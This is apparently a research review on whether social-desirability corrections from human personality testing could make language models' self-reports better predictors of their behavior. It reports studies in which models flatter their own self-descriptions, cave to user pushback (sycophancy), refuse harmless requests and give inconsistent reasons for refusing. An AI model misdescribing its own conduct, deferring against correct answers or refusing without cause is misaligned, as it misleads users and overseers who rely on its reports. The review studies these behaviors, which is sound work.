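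More recent meta-analyses compare matched samples, which reduces the chance that differences in jobs or tests obscure the effect of faking. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, collected 80 pairs of samples. In each pair, one sample answered honestly and the other had a reason to fake, either instructions from the researchers or a job application. Faking lowered validity by 0.05 to 0.08, depending on the trait, leaving it at 64 to 72 percent of its level in the honest samples. Validity also fell in the 25 pairs with real applicants.

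*Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, found a larger gap in matched studies, where validity was 0.27 when little depended on the answers and 0.12 when a job did. In unmatched studies the figures were 0.17 and 0.13, about the same difference as Watrin and colleagues found. A 2025 review by Dunlop, Xia and Anglim, *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, also concludes that the meta-analytic evidence supports a decline in validity from faking.

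This weakens the older claim that faking is harmless, and Loy and colleagues recommend statistical corrections partly for this reason. But their comparison measures how much validity faking removes, not whether a correction restores any of it.

The previous section's model of random distortion gives a rough estimate of how much validity partialling could restore. Suppose distortion unrelated to either the trait or performance lowers a test's validity from 0.20 to 0.136, a loss in the middle of Speer and colleagues' range. A scale that measured this distortion perfectly would correlate about 0.73 with the self-reports, and partialling it out would restore the full 0.20. A scale that correlates only 0.43 with them, as in the Colorado sample, would raise validity to 0.15 at most. This assumes that none of the 0.43 reflects real differences in conscientiousness. It is therefore quite possible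 that faking lowers validity substantially and that the usual correction restores very little of the loss.

Watrin and colleagues counted only supervisors' ratings, which are also common elsewhere in the literature and raise a separate problem. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, note that someone who is good at managing impressions may look better to the boss as well as on the questionnaire, for example by explaining away failures or working hard only when the boss is watching. Part of the correlation between questionnaire and rating would then come from that skill. Partialling would remove that part and seem to reduce validity, even if the corrected score better predicted what the person actually did.

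Tests of language models can avoid this problem by counting behavior directly, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer. The problem returns if another model grades the conduct and scores agreeable or confident answers higher. Turnover among the truck drivers is the main human evidence here that doesn't rely on anyone's impression, and it also showed no loss of validity from distortion.

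### When correction helps

Rosse and colleagues cite four studies in which correction improved validity (Douglas, McDaniel and Snell, 1996; Hunt and colleagues, 1996; Paajanen, 1987; and Kamp) and six in which it made no significant difference. A few positive results among many null ones could be due to chance, or they could come from settings where the correction works.

The wider research on faking is similarly divided. Campion, a former journal editor and coauthor of the paper by Morgeson and colleagues, reviewed 112 articles on faking that had appeared by May 2002. Of the eighteen that dealt with its effect on validity, eight found an effect and ten did not. This count gives small and large studies equal weight and ignores the size of the effects. The articles also addressed different questions. Hough and colleagues, for example, compared the validity of personality scores in people who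 answered accurately and people whose answers were overly desirable, and fewer than a third of the comparisons showed a significant difference. This comparison tests whether overly desirable responding moderates validity. Rosse and colleagues point out that the participants were military personnel who had already been sworn in.

One reason for the disagreement may be that faking is associated with good performance in some jobs and bad performance in others. Tett and Simonet cite a study in which people who faked more were better at sales, which makes some sense because faking a questionnaire is a way of selling oneself. A later study of retail sales found no relation. Tett and Simonet also cite work in which people who exaggerated their conscientiousness engaged in more counterproductive behavior.

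Such differences can cancel out in an average. In the earlier example, a self-report has a validity of 0.15 and correlates 0.43 with desirability. Partialling lowers its validity to 0.12 in jobs where desirability correlates 0.10 with performance, and raises it to 0.21 in jobs where that correlation is −0.10. Pooling equal numbers of both kinds of job would give an average corrected validity of about 0.17 and a correlation of 0 between desirability and performance. The nearly zero correlation that Ones and colleagues found is thus compatible with corrections that help in some jobs and hurt in others. Rosse and colleagues make the related criticism that the meta-analysis did not test whether the type of job made a difference.

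They also suggest where a negative correlation is likely. A taste for pleasing answers might help someone who deals briefly with many customers, but it would be a serious fault in an auditor or a bank examiner, who must give correct answers even when they are unwelcome. Some of the behavior researchers want to predict in language models is closer to the auditor's case. A model that gives socially desirable answers on a questionnaire may also give users the answers they want to hear, and then the desirability score would predict how readily it abandons correct answers when users object. Partialling would have a better chance of improving prediction there than it has had with general job performance. This is a conjecture, and the opposite is also possible, because training that makes a model describe itself as principled might also make its behavior somewhat more principled.

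Tett and Simonet object to relying on correlations alone. They argue that a conscientiousness test should measure conscientiousness, so faking is a problem even when it makes the test predict better. Someone who only wants to predict performance in the same kind of job can disregard this objection, but it matters more when the situation changes. A self-report that predicts sales ratings because it measures social skill may be useless for predicting careful bookkeeping. Developers want self-reports from models largely to predict behavior in situations they haven't tested.

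According to *A Meta‐Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style*, desirability scales may have failed to improve validity because distortion does little harm, because the scales measure it poorly, or because they also measure real traits. The matched comparisons by Speer and colleagues and by Loy and colleagues make it hard to argue that distortion does little harm among job applicants, so the scales are more likely the problem.

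## What human desirability scales turn out to measure

Desirability scales count claims to many virtues as exaggeration, but some people really do gossip less, follow more rules or worry less than others, and they also score high. A scale may therefore measure both real trait differences, which psychologists call substance, and exaggeration, which they call style. If it does, partialling out the score removes both from the self-report.

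Nobody can tell from the answers alone whether a respondent is lying or really behaves that well. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2022), in *Why it is impossible to give the right response*, give the example of a job applicant who reads the statement "I never cover up my mistakes". Agreeing looks like a lie, but disagreeing means admitting a fault. To find out what a "yes" means, researchers have to check the scores against evidence other than self-report, such as a spouse's opinion of the respondent or how much money the respondent gives away in an experiment.

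### Ratings by spouses and acquaintances

McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, asked 215 adults aged 27 to 89 to describe their own neuroticism (a tendency towards distress), extraversion and openness to experience. Their spouses rated them on the same traits. McCrae and Costa then corrected the self-reports with the Marlowe-Crowne scale and with the Lie scale of the Eysenck Personality Inventory. In most cases the corrected self-reports agreed less well with the spouses' ratings, whereas they should have agreed better if the scales measured distortion.

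*Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings* (Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues, 2019) reports the clearest drop for neuroticism, where correcting with the Marlowe-Crowne scale lowered the correlation between self-reports and spouse ratings from 0.58 to 0.49. People with high desirability scores had described themselves as less neurotic (*r* = −0.49). By the semipartial formula, this drop implies that their spouses also rated them as less neurotic (*r* ≈ −0.31). The correction would have raised agreement only if that second correlation had been weaker than about −0.15. The correction could remove little from the other two traits, because the Marlowe-Crowne scale correlated only 0.15 with extraversion and −0.13 with openness.

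In *On the invalidity of validity scales*, Piedmont, McCrae and colleagues (2000) tested several kinds of scales that test publishers include to correct biased answers or flag invalid questionnaires. They studied 178 volunteers, each rated by two acquaintances. The scales were of no use in this sample, and a partial replication with 1,728 people found no consistent support for them.

Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues object that spouses may flatter their partners, just as people flatter themselves. If both exaggerate, self-reports and spouse ratings will agree partly because of the exaggeration, and correcting only the self-reports can lower that agreement even when the desirability scale measures pure style. They tested this with 70 couples in Iceland. One partner gave a self-report, the other rated that person, and both completed the Marlowe-Crowne scale about themselves. Spouses with higher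 desirability scores rated their partners as less neurotic (r = −0.27), more agreeable (0.24) and more conscientious (0.33). Because the scale asks raters about themselves rather than their partners, the researchers attribute these correlations to distortion.

The objection is a good one, but it probably explains only part of the 1983 result. Even if both partners had the same tendency to flatter, this would produce a correlation of only about −0.27 between a respondent's desirability score and the spouse's rating of the respondent's neuroticism, which is weaker than the −0.31 implied by McCrae and Costa's figures. If the partners' tendencies correlated 0.3, the figure would be −0.08, and the correction should have raised agreement from 0.58 to about 0.62. This argument is rough, because with 70 couples the −0.27 has a margin of error of more than 0.2. McCrae and Costa's respondents were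 also anonymous volunteers with little reason to fake, so there was little deliberate distortion for the scales to measure.

*Rethinking Trait Conceptions of Social Desirability Scales* (de Vries et al., 2014) compared students' answers about themselves on Paulhus's desirability inventory with answers about them from friends, relatives or partners (N = 1,106). The two sets of answers correlated at 0.45 for impression management and 0.34 for self-deceptive enhancement. Honesty-humility, a personality trait centered on honesty and integrity, was by far the best predictor of impression management, so using the scale to identify liars may flag honest people.

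There is good evidence of style as well. *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* (2007) reports on two groups of army officer trainees (57 and 62 people) who completed desirability scales when they applied and again three years later. They generally scored higher as applicants, presumably because they wanted to get in. But those who scored high compared with the others as applicants also tended to do so later. In a third group of 70 people, spouses' reports supported the self-reports on both scales.

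### Separating traits from distortion

Connelly and Chang (2016) went furthest in working out why correction fails. In *A Meta‐Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style*, they tested the three explanations already mentioned: that distortion is harmless, that the scales miss it, and that the scales also measure real traits.

Choosing between these explanations requires a way to measure traits and distortion separately. Connelly and Chang pooled earlier studies into one table of correlations among self-ratings on several traits, other people's ratings of the same traits, desirability scores and performance. They treated what self-ratings and others' ratings have in common as the trait, and what is unique to self-ratings as a separate factor, self-report method variance. Someone who claims to be more careful, kinder and calmer than their acquaintances think would score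 high on this factor. Connelly and Chang could then estimate how strongly the traits and the self-report factor each influenced desirability scores and performance.

The results count against the first explanation. Self-report method variance was negatively related to performance, so people who described themselves more favorably than others described them tended to perform worse. This variance would suppress the relation between self-reported personality and performance, so removing it should make self-reports more valid. The second explanation is at best partly right. The desirability scales did pick up some of the distortion, but conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness influenced the scales even more strongly. Connelly and Chang conclude that the influence of these traits probably outweighs the scales' benefits.

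An invented example shows how a correction can fail even when distortion lowers validity. Suppose a self-report correlates 0.8 with a trait and 0.6 with distortion, and the trait and distortion are unrelated. Performance correlates 0.25 with the trait and −0.10 with distortion. The self-report then has a validity of 0.14, and removing the distortion completely would raise it to 0.25. The table shows how partialling out each of four desirability scales would change the validity.

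| Scale's correlation with the trait | Scale's correlation with distortion | Scale's correlation with performance | Validity after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The scale in the bottom row is most like those Connelly and Chang describe. It detects some distortion, but correcting with it lowers validity from 0.14 to 0.10 because the correction removes more of the trait than of the distortion. The scale in the third row measures both the trait and the distortion, but it has zero correlation with performance because their effects cancel out. The near-zero correlations between desirability and job performance in the hiring research could therefore occur even if the scales measure real traits. Ones and colleagues concluded from the same meta-analysis that desirability scores are related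 to real individual differences.

If Connelly and Chang are right, the human studies show only that the usual scales can't remove desirable responding without also removing useful information, not that desirable responding is harmless. Correction could still work for respondents whose desirability scores contained little of that information.

However, their analysis covered only Paulhus's inventory and relied on ratings by people who usually like the person they are rating, as Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021) point out in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*. If friends exaggerate someone's virtues in the same way as that person does, the analysis counts the shared exaggeration as a trait and overstates how much the scales measure real traits. Friends may also be poor judges of some traits, including honesty. The self-report factor includes some accurate self-knowledge as well as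 flattery, since people know things about themselves that their acquaintances don't. But its negative relation to performance suggests that this knowledge was not the main part of it.

Leising and colleagues avoided the problem of loyal friends by using strangers as raters. They filmed 201 people doing 17 tasks, such as telling a joke, singing a song and phoning a neighbor to complain about loud music. Each participant then watched the recordings and rated their own behavior and that of four other people. Four strangers also rated each participant. The researchers measured bias as how much more favorable a self-rating was than the strangers' ratings and the participant's own ratings of others would predict.

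Paulhus's inventory correlated 0.36 with this bias and a German desirability scale 0.25. A standard self-esteem questionnaire also reached 0.36, so the desirability scales were no better at detecting self-flattery than a test designed for something else. Unlike self-esteem scores, desirability scores were almost unrelated to how favorably strangers rated the participants. Leising and colleagues note that this could mean the scales measure how people answer rather than what they are like, the opposite of what Connelly and Chang's analysis suggests. They add that this interpretation depends on whether behavior in the laboratory is typical of behavior elsewhere. Jokes and songs may be poor evidence of whether someone is careful at work or keeps promises, so this seems a weak test of the traits that Connelly and Chang found in the scales.

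Leising and colleagues also tested a correction for bias that did not use a desirability scale. Participants rated their own intelligence and took three short intelligence tests. The bias measure and the test scores each correlated 0.26 with self-rated intelligence. Yet controlling for the bias measure raised the correlation between self-rated and tested intelligence only from 0.26 to 0.27. The semipartial formula gives about this result when bias is unrelated to intelligence and only moderately related to the self-rating. Even a desirability scale that measured only bias would therefore hardly have improved the correlation here. Leising and colleagues think larger gains are possible where people have stronger reasons to exaggerate, as in hiring.

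### Generosity and cheating

Ratings are still opinions, so tests that use behavior are more convincing. The meta-analysis by Lanz and colleagues pooled 41 samples with 8,980 participants who had completed a desirability scale and played at least one of six economic games: the dictator game, the ultimatum game, the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the commons dilemma. In the dictator game, for example, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In all six games, players can benefit others at a cost to themselves, which most people regard as admirable.

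Lanz and colleagues reasoned that if desirability scales measure substance, scores should correlate positively with generosity. If the scales measure style, high scorers claim virtues they lack, and the correlation should be negative. The pooled correlation was 0.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.07. They consider this too small to support either interpretation and think the scales most likely measure a mixture of both.

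Their prediction for style is questionable, though. If how much people exaggerate is unrelated to how generous they are, desirability scores should be unrelated to generosity too. The correlation would be negative only if selfish people exaggerated more than generous ones. A result near zero could therefore come from a perfect measure of style, which is the ideal case for partialling. It could also come from a mixture whose parts cancel out, or from a scale that measures nothing relevant to generosity. We can't tell which explanation is right from the pooled correlation, but it does rule out a strong average relation in either direction, at least for games like these.

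When the games were hypothetical, desirability scores correlated 0.07 with generosity. When players could win or lose real money, the correlation was 0.02, and the difference was statistically significant. This suggests that the scales capture some response style, since giving away imaginary money costs nothing and looks good. Anonymity should matter for the same reason, but the correlation was about the same online (0.02) as offline (0.04). It also didn't detectably depend on which scale the researchers used. In the six samples that scored the two parts of Paulhus's inventory separately, the correlations were 0.07 for impression management and 0.03 for self-deceptive enhancement.

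With correlations this small, controlling for desirability would hardly change the validity of a self-report of generosity that overlaps only moderately with desirability. However, the games involved small sums, and one or two decisions are a noisy measure of how generous someone is. Lanz and colleagues adjusted for random error in the desirability scales but not in the games, so the true correlations may be somewhat stronger.

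A better way to detect style is to compare what people claim with what they do. Müller and Moshagen did this in a 2019 study that the meta-analysis includes. Their participants played the dictator game both hypothetically and for real money. Those with higher impression management scores showed a larger gap between their hypothetical and real choices, which suggests exaggeration. But high scorers also behaved more honestly in a separate cheating task, so the scale appeared to measure both exaggeration and honesty.

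In *Dishonest responding or true virtue?* (2015), Zettler and colleagues gave the impression management part of Paulhus's inventory to people who had no particular reason to make a good impression. The participants then did an anonymous task in which they could earn money by cheating. People with low scores cheated more. Someone who had used the scale to find liars would have trusted the people more likely to cheat, and partialling the scale out of a self-report of honesty could remove information that predicts honest behavior.

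The scales may be more closely related to cheating than to generosity because of the content of their items. One impression management item reads, "I always obey laws, even if I am unlikely to get caught." This nearly describes an anonymous cheating task but has little to do with sharing money. The same scale could therefore be a reasonable measure of response style for one behavior and mostly reflect real differences in conduct for another. Before correcting a self-report, researchers should check how the desirability scale relates to the specific behavior they want to predict.

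### Substance, style or neither

The strongest version of the substance reading comes from Uziel's 2010 review, *Rethinking Social Desirability Scales*. Uziel judged impression management scales by six criteria and found them unsatisfactory as measures of response style. Evidence on social behavior, well-being, health and job performance tended to suggest that high scorers are well-adjusted people who get on with others, rather than defensive people with fragile self-esteem. Uziel proposes that the scales measure self-control, especially in dealing with other people. If so, subtracting the score from a self-report of reliability would penalize people for their self-control, which is part of what makes them reliable.

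*Substantive individual differences in social desirability* (Perinelli, 2026) uses data from 2,648 Dutch adults who answered a ten-item desirability scale every year from 2019 to 2024. People largely kept their positions relative to one another, average scores rose over time, and the scores were related to the Big Five traits. Changes in a person's desirability score also went along with changes in job satisfaction. Perinelli takes this as support for a real trait, but a habit of giving flattering answers could be just as stable and could also make people report more satisfaction with their jobs. Because every measure was a self-report, the study can't separate a real trait from an answering habit as well as the cheating experiments can.

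The scales may also be poor measures of both style and substance. A good measure of style should at least detect people who are faking, but the evidence on whether these scales do is mixed. Lanz and colleagues cite research in which the Marlowe-Crowne scale detected faking better than Paulhus's inventory, and another study in which only Paulhus's inventory detected it. Noteborn, Hildebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Examining a Dutch short form of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding*, found that neither impression management nor self-deceptive enhancement detected response bias in their sample. The scales are also vague measures of substance, because one total can combine self-control, honesty and calmness. Lanz and colleagues recommend that researchers study such traits with questionnaires designed for them.

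The evidence best fits the view that desirability scales measure a mixture of virtue and lying. Scores rise when people apply for a job, and high scorers seem to be more generous with imaginary money, which suggests some lying. But lying alone would not explain why acquaintances partly confirm the scores or why high scorers cheat less. The proportions probably vary with the items and the situation, which makes it hard to choose one correction that works everywhere.

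A different kind of scale might separate distortion from real virtue. Perinelli describes work by Alexander and colleagues (2025), who wrote one set of items about a lasting concern with other people's opinions and another about the survey itself, such as whether respondents had made sure their answers met others' expectations. The second set asks about distortion directly, so real virtues should affect it less. But it still relies on self-reports, and someone who has just given flattering answers has an obvious reason to deny having done so.

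## How well uncorrected self-reports predict what models do

A desirability correction for language models is worth using only if corrected self-reports predict behavior better than raw ones do. Raw self-reports range from useless to nearly perfect as predictors, depending largely on how closely the question matches the behavior.

### Broad personality traits

Researchers first tried questionnaires written for people. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave the Big Five Inventory and a self-control questionnaire to 12 chat models, from the small Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They compared the answers with behavior in tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the models decided how many cards to turn over at the risk of a penalty. A word-association test measured social bias. The researchers used factual questions to check whether a model's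 confidence matched its accuracy and stayed the same on review. To measure sycophancy, they posed moral dilemmas with no correct answer and recorded whether a model switched sides after a user disagreed.

Research on humans suggests which direction many associations between self-reported traits and task behavior should run. For example, agreeable people conform more. In models, only about 24 percent of the trait-task associations were statistically significant, and 52 percent of the significant ones ran in the human direction, about what chance would give. Some large models matched the human direction more often (Qwen3-235B in 82 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 68 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 64 percent), but only Qwen's result was distinguishable from chance.

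A self-report can predict a model's behavior without matching the human pattern. If a model reported more agreeableness in the settings where it was less sycophantic, the questionnaire would still predict sycophancy, but in the opposite direction from people. And 24 percent is well above the 5 percent of significant results that chance alone would usually produce. But a developer would have to measure the behavior first to learn the direction of the relation, and self-reports are meant to make that unnecessary. A correction would therefore have to make the direction reliable as well as strengthen the relation.

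Han and colleagues also instructed the models to adopt an agreeable persona, which greatly raised self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on sycophancy. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed the questionnaire answers but not risk-taking in the card game. Self-reports can evidently vary a lot for reasons unrelated to behavior, and those reasons need not involve social desirability.

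Kocielnik and colleagues later gave the Big Five questionnaire to eleven models in the same conversation as the behavioral tasks, which should make it easier for the models' answers to match their behavior. For risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the best trait for each task had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 correlations, three were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and two of those were in the wrong direction. When the models had personas, the questionnaire was about as internally consistent as it is in people, so unreliable answers don't seem to explain the weak correlations. Broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviors in people either, so even candid answers might not predict much.

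Models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks on average, as theory predicts. But models that described themselves as more open showed more social bias, which contradicts theory. Eleven models are too few to establish either pattern.

### Questions written for language models

Human personality questionnaires may cover the wrong topics for models. Contreras wrote 300 items about chatbot habits, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. A factor analysis, which groups items that models tend to answer alike, reduced the rating items to five traits. Each model also answered 20 everyday prompts five times. People rated 300 of these 2,500 responses, and three language models rated all of them.

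| Trait | Self-report and human ratings (*r*) | Self-report and model judges (*r*) | Human ratings and model judges (*r*) | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

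The mean correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise can't explain such a low correlation, since the noise ceilings for the five traits ranged from 0.55 to 0.78.

Verbosity was the exception, at 0.40, although its confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming the result would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a response (*r* = 0.12). It correlated more with how often a model offered further help (0.35), so the models may have been reporting a tendency to add extras more than to write at length.

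The most informative case in which self-reports failed to predict behavior is guardedness, a tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests. Human raters measured guardedness more reliably than any other trait and agreed best with the model judges about it, yet self-reports correlated −0.14 with the human ratings. Contreras suggests that models describe themselves as careful regardless of how cautious they are, because caution is more "normatively loaded" in training than elaboration is.

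The study doesn't test this hypothesis about desirability. The hypothesis also requires that some models overstate their caution more than others. Some may even understate it, since developers also try to train away needless refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but raters judged it slightly more guarded than average. If different models learn different ideas of what looks good, a desirability scale scored the same way for all of them would capture the distortion poorly.

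A correction for guardedness would also need to be large. If desirability scores correlated 0.5 with self-reported guardedness, they would have to correlate −0.80 with rated guardedness to raise the correlation between self-reports and ratings from −0.14 to a modest 0.30. A correlation of −0.80 is slightly stronger than the reliability of the ratings allows. If desirability scores correlated 0.7 with self-reports, the required correlation would be −0.51. The models that answered most flatteringly would then have to be much less guarded than the others.

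The questionnaire's Responsiveness trait is a rough substitute for a desirability score. Contreras describes it as a broad "good assistant" factor, covering habits such as adapting to the user and engaging with the request. But self-reported guardedness correlated at most 0.09 with any other trait. Partialling out Responsiveness would therefore change the −0.14 correlation between self-reported and rated guardedness by less than 0.05, even if Responsiveness correlated 0.5 with rated guardedness.

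Contreras used partial correlations to check whether length, formatting and exclamation marks explained the results for Responsiveness. Controlling for these features raised the correlation between self-reports and human ratings from 0.18 to 0.30, and the correlation between self-reports and model judges' ratings from 0.53 to 0.67. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.30 is not distinguishable from zero. The analysis controlled for the style of the models' responses to users, not for how they answer questionnaires, so it was not a desirability correction.

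Self-reported Responsiveness matched model judges' ratings significantly better than it matched people's ratings (*p* = 0.04, with no adjustment for multiple tests). If the judges' ratings and the self-reports reflect the same idea of what a good assistant sounds like, using those ratings to test a correction in future could make a useful correction look harmful, as supervisors' ratings can in hiring research.

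Contreras had already tried to make unflattering answers easier to give. One item reads "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable", because asking models whether they refuse unnecessarily produces uniform denials. Contreras did not compare these items with blunter ones, so the effect of the softer wording is unknown. The questionnaire also included scenarios in which a model picked the response it would be most likely to give. The models' rankings on these scenarios were almost unrelated to their rankings on the rating items for the same habits (mean *r* = −0.07), and such disagreement makes a self-report hard to correct.

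### Level and order in advice

Matching the question more closely to the behavior doesn't guarantee better prediction. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned 155 items from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into statements about giving advice. In one, the respondent recommends putting yourself in the other person's shoes when you are upset with them. From these statements, the researchers generated 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks which of two actions to take, one consistent with the statement and one opposed to it. Each of 25 models rated its agreement with the statements from 1 to 7 and advised the user 20 times in each scenario.

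In one scenario, a sale on trips to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking, while all the human raters preferred to wait. The researchers excluded clear cases like this one by comparing self-reports with advice only in scenarios where fewer than 70 percent of people agreed. They reasoned that an adviser who generally recommends empathy can sensibly advise against it where it would do harm. Including the clear cases made the relation between self-reports and advice even weaker.

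The level of the self-reports did not match the models' behavior. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The models seem to have flattered themselves, but the evidence is weaker than in Blandfort and Pawar's pushback test, which measured both reports and behavior as percentages. A rating of 3 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular share of impulsive recommendations, and the instructions forced the models to choose one action in each dilemma.

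Self-reports also predicted order poorly. A model's self-report was often a poor guide to whether it would recommend, say, assertive actions more often than other models did. Within a single model, advice did not reliably follow the statements the model agreed with most, and for several traits the relation was negative. A desirability correction could in principle improve the predicted order, but not the predicted level.

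Each model answered consistently, so inconsistent behavior is not a good explanation for the self-reports' failure to rank the models correctly. Even where people were evenly divided, more than 90 percent of a model's 20 answers typically favored the same action. Different models also tended to give the same advice. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models, average agreement never fell below 83 percent. The differences between models that any self-report could predict, corrected or not, are therefore limited.

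A correction is more promising for the comparison within each model, because that comparison covers 155 statements. Correcting within a single model requires a separate measure of social desirability for each situation. The scenarios and code are public, so researchers could get this measure by asking people how good it looks to agree with each statement, then partial those ratings out of the models' answers.

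### Intentions about a specific behavior

Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom also wrote *The Personality Illusion*, suspected that the earlier study had failed partly because Big Five traits are too broad. They turned to the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people's intentions predict their actions, and that those intentions depend on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control. Its questionnaires name the exact behavior, such as flipping cards carefully in the card game. In people, intentions measured this way have a correlation of about 0.47 with behavior.

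Each questionnaire had two versions that described different policies. The card game versions described avoiding losses or pursuing gains, and the sycophancy versions described using independent judgment or deferring when uncertain. The researchers scored how well the model's behavior fitted the policy in the questionnaire. When the self-reports and behavior came from the same conversation, they correlated 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. Including the test of implicit bias lowered the average to 0.25.

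| Task | Self-report | Same conversation (*r*) | Separate conversations (*r*) | Difference scores, same conversation (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | −0.37 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.16 |

Measuring self-reports and behavior in separate conversations is more realistic, since a deployed model usually won't have a questionnaire in its context. In that setting, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between the two across the tasks. Llama 3.3 70B also reported 0 for every subject in Blandfort and Pawar's pushback test, so a model's self-reports can be informative on one set of questions and useless on another.

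The sycophancy result did not hold in separate conversations because the questionnaire had changed the models' behavior in the shared one. After answering questions about independent judgment, the models almost never gave in to the user, whereas in a separate conversation Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 switched their answers most of the time. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) found that asking models to rate states such as interest and focus can also disturb what the questions are meant to measure inside the model. The average of 0.40 is therefore the wrong baseline for predicting deployed behavior, and for sycophancy the right one is about zero.

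Another weakness of the correlations in the table's first two numerical columns is that each combines answers about two policies. Suppose a model rates its intention to categorize people without bias at 5 and its intention to follow quick intuition at 2, but gives the same stereotyped answers in both cases. Its behavior fits the unbiased policy badly and the intuitive policy well, so the higher intention goes with the worse fit and the correlation is negative.

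Kocielnik and colleagues compare the negative correlation for implicit bias to the way people's efforts to suppress a bias can backfire. A simpler explanation is that the models endorsed the policy that looked better but behaved much the same under both. Most of them did give strongly stereotyped answers in both kinds of conversation. If this explanation is right, the correlation of −0.59 is largely a product of socially desirable responding.

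### Removing response style

To check for differences in how models use rating scales, Kocielnik and colleagues also subtracted the self-report about one policy from the self-report about the other for each model and setting. They did the same with the behavior, then correlated the two differences across 297 pairs.

Subtracting one self-rating from another removes a general habit of giving high ratings, because the habit raises both. It removes socially desirable responding only when both policies being rated look equally good. Otherwise, the difference score can preserve that bias or even amplify it. For example, if socially desirable responding adds 1 point to the rating for independent judgment and takes 1 point off the rating for deferring to others, it inflates the difference by 2 points.

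The correlation for risk-taking rose from 0.22 to 0.46, so models that expressed a stronger preference for gains over losses also tended to change their play more between the two versions. For sycophancy, it fell from 0.47 to about zero. The original correlation had come from the contrast between the two questionnaires, and the size of the gap in a model's intentions did not predict the gap in its behavior. For implicit bias, the correlation went from negative to weakly positive. The honesty figure has no clear meaning because its two policies, calibrating confidence and keeping it stable, are not opposites.

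Removing response style alone doesn't explain these changes. The main correlations are calculated within each model and then averaged, which already excludes any constant tendency to rate everything high. The difference scores pool all eleven models and, for every task except honesty, use the raw behavior instead of its fit with the policy.

Of the four tasks, risk-taking comes closest to a case where difference scores would also remove desirability, because neither caution nor boldness in a card game looks clearly more virtuous. But for the same reason, the self-reports probably contained little flattery to remove, so the rise to 0.46 is weak evidence that a desirability correction would help. The 0.46 also comes from shared conversations, where the questionnaire could influence how the model played.

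### Preferences that predict advice

Some self-reports predict behavior in separate conversations. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five unnamed frontier models which they preferred in every pair of 72 potential donation recipients. In separate queries, the researchers asked the models to advise a user who was choosing between two recipients. Each model's ranking by stated preference had a correlation of between 0.94 and 0.98 with its ranking by advice. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

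These are by far the highest figures in this research, but "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt for advice also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give an opinion. Refusals are a harder test, because the models hadn't reported anything about when they would refuse. They more often refused to give advice when the choice involved recipients they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

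Stated preferences were much worse at predicting the quality of the models' work. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, but by less than 1 percentage point. A third model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relation. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers detected no effect of preferences, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

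The models' stated reasons for refusing were less trustworthy than their preferences. On the reading questions, when the money would go to a recipient it liked less, one model was more likely to object that answering would be cheating. A consistent rule against cheating wouldn't depend on who received the money.

Slama and colleagues did not measure how good it looks to favor each recipient, so their study can't show what a desirability correction would do. Correction might well make the predictions worse if a model favors whatever looks good in both its self-reports and its advice, because it would remove something that helps predict the advice. For example, if the preferences and the advice each correlated 0.8 with how admirable the recipients seem, and 0.95 with each other, partialling admirability out of the preferences would lower their correlation with the advice to 0.52.

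## How much of a model's questionnaire profile is desirability

Partialling out a desirability score removes whatever it shares with a self-report, so the effect for language models depends on why some models score higher on desirability than others. A model may score higher because it overstates its good qualities more, but also because it agrees more readily with any statement, makes different claims about having feelings, or actually behaves better.

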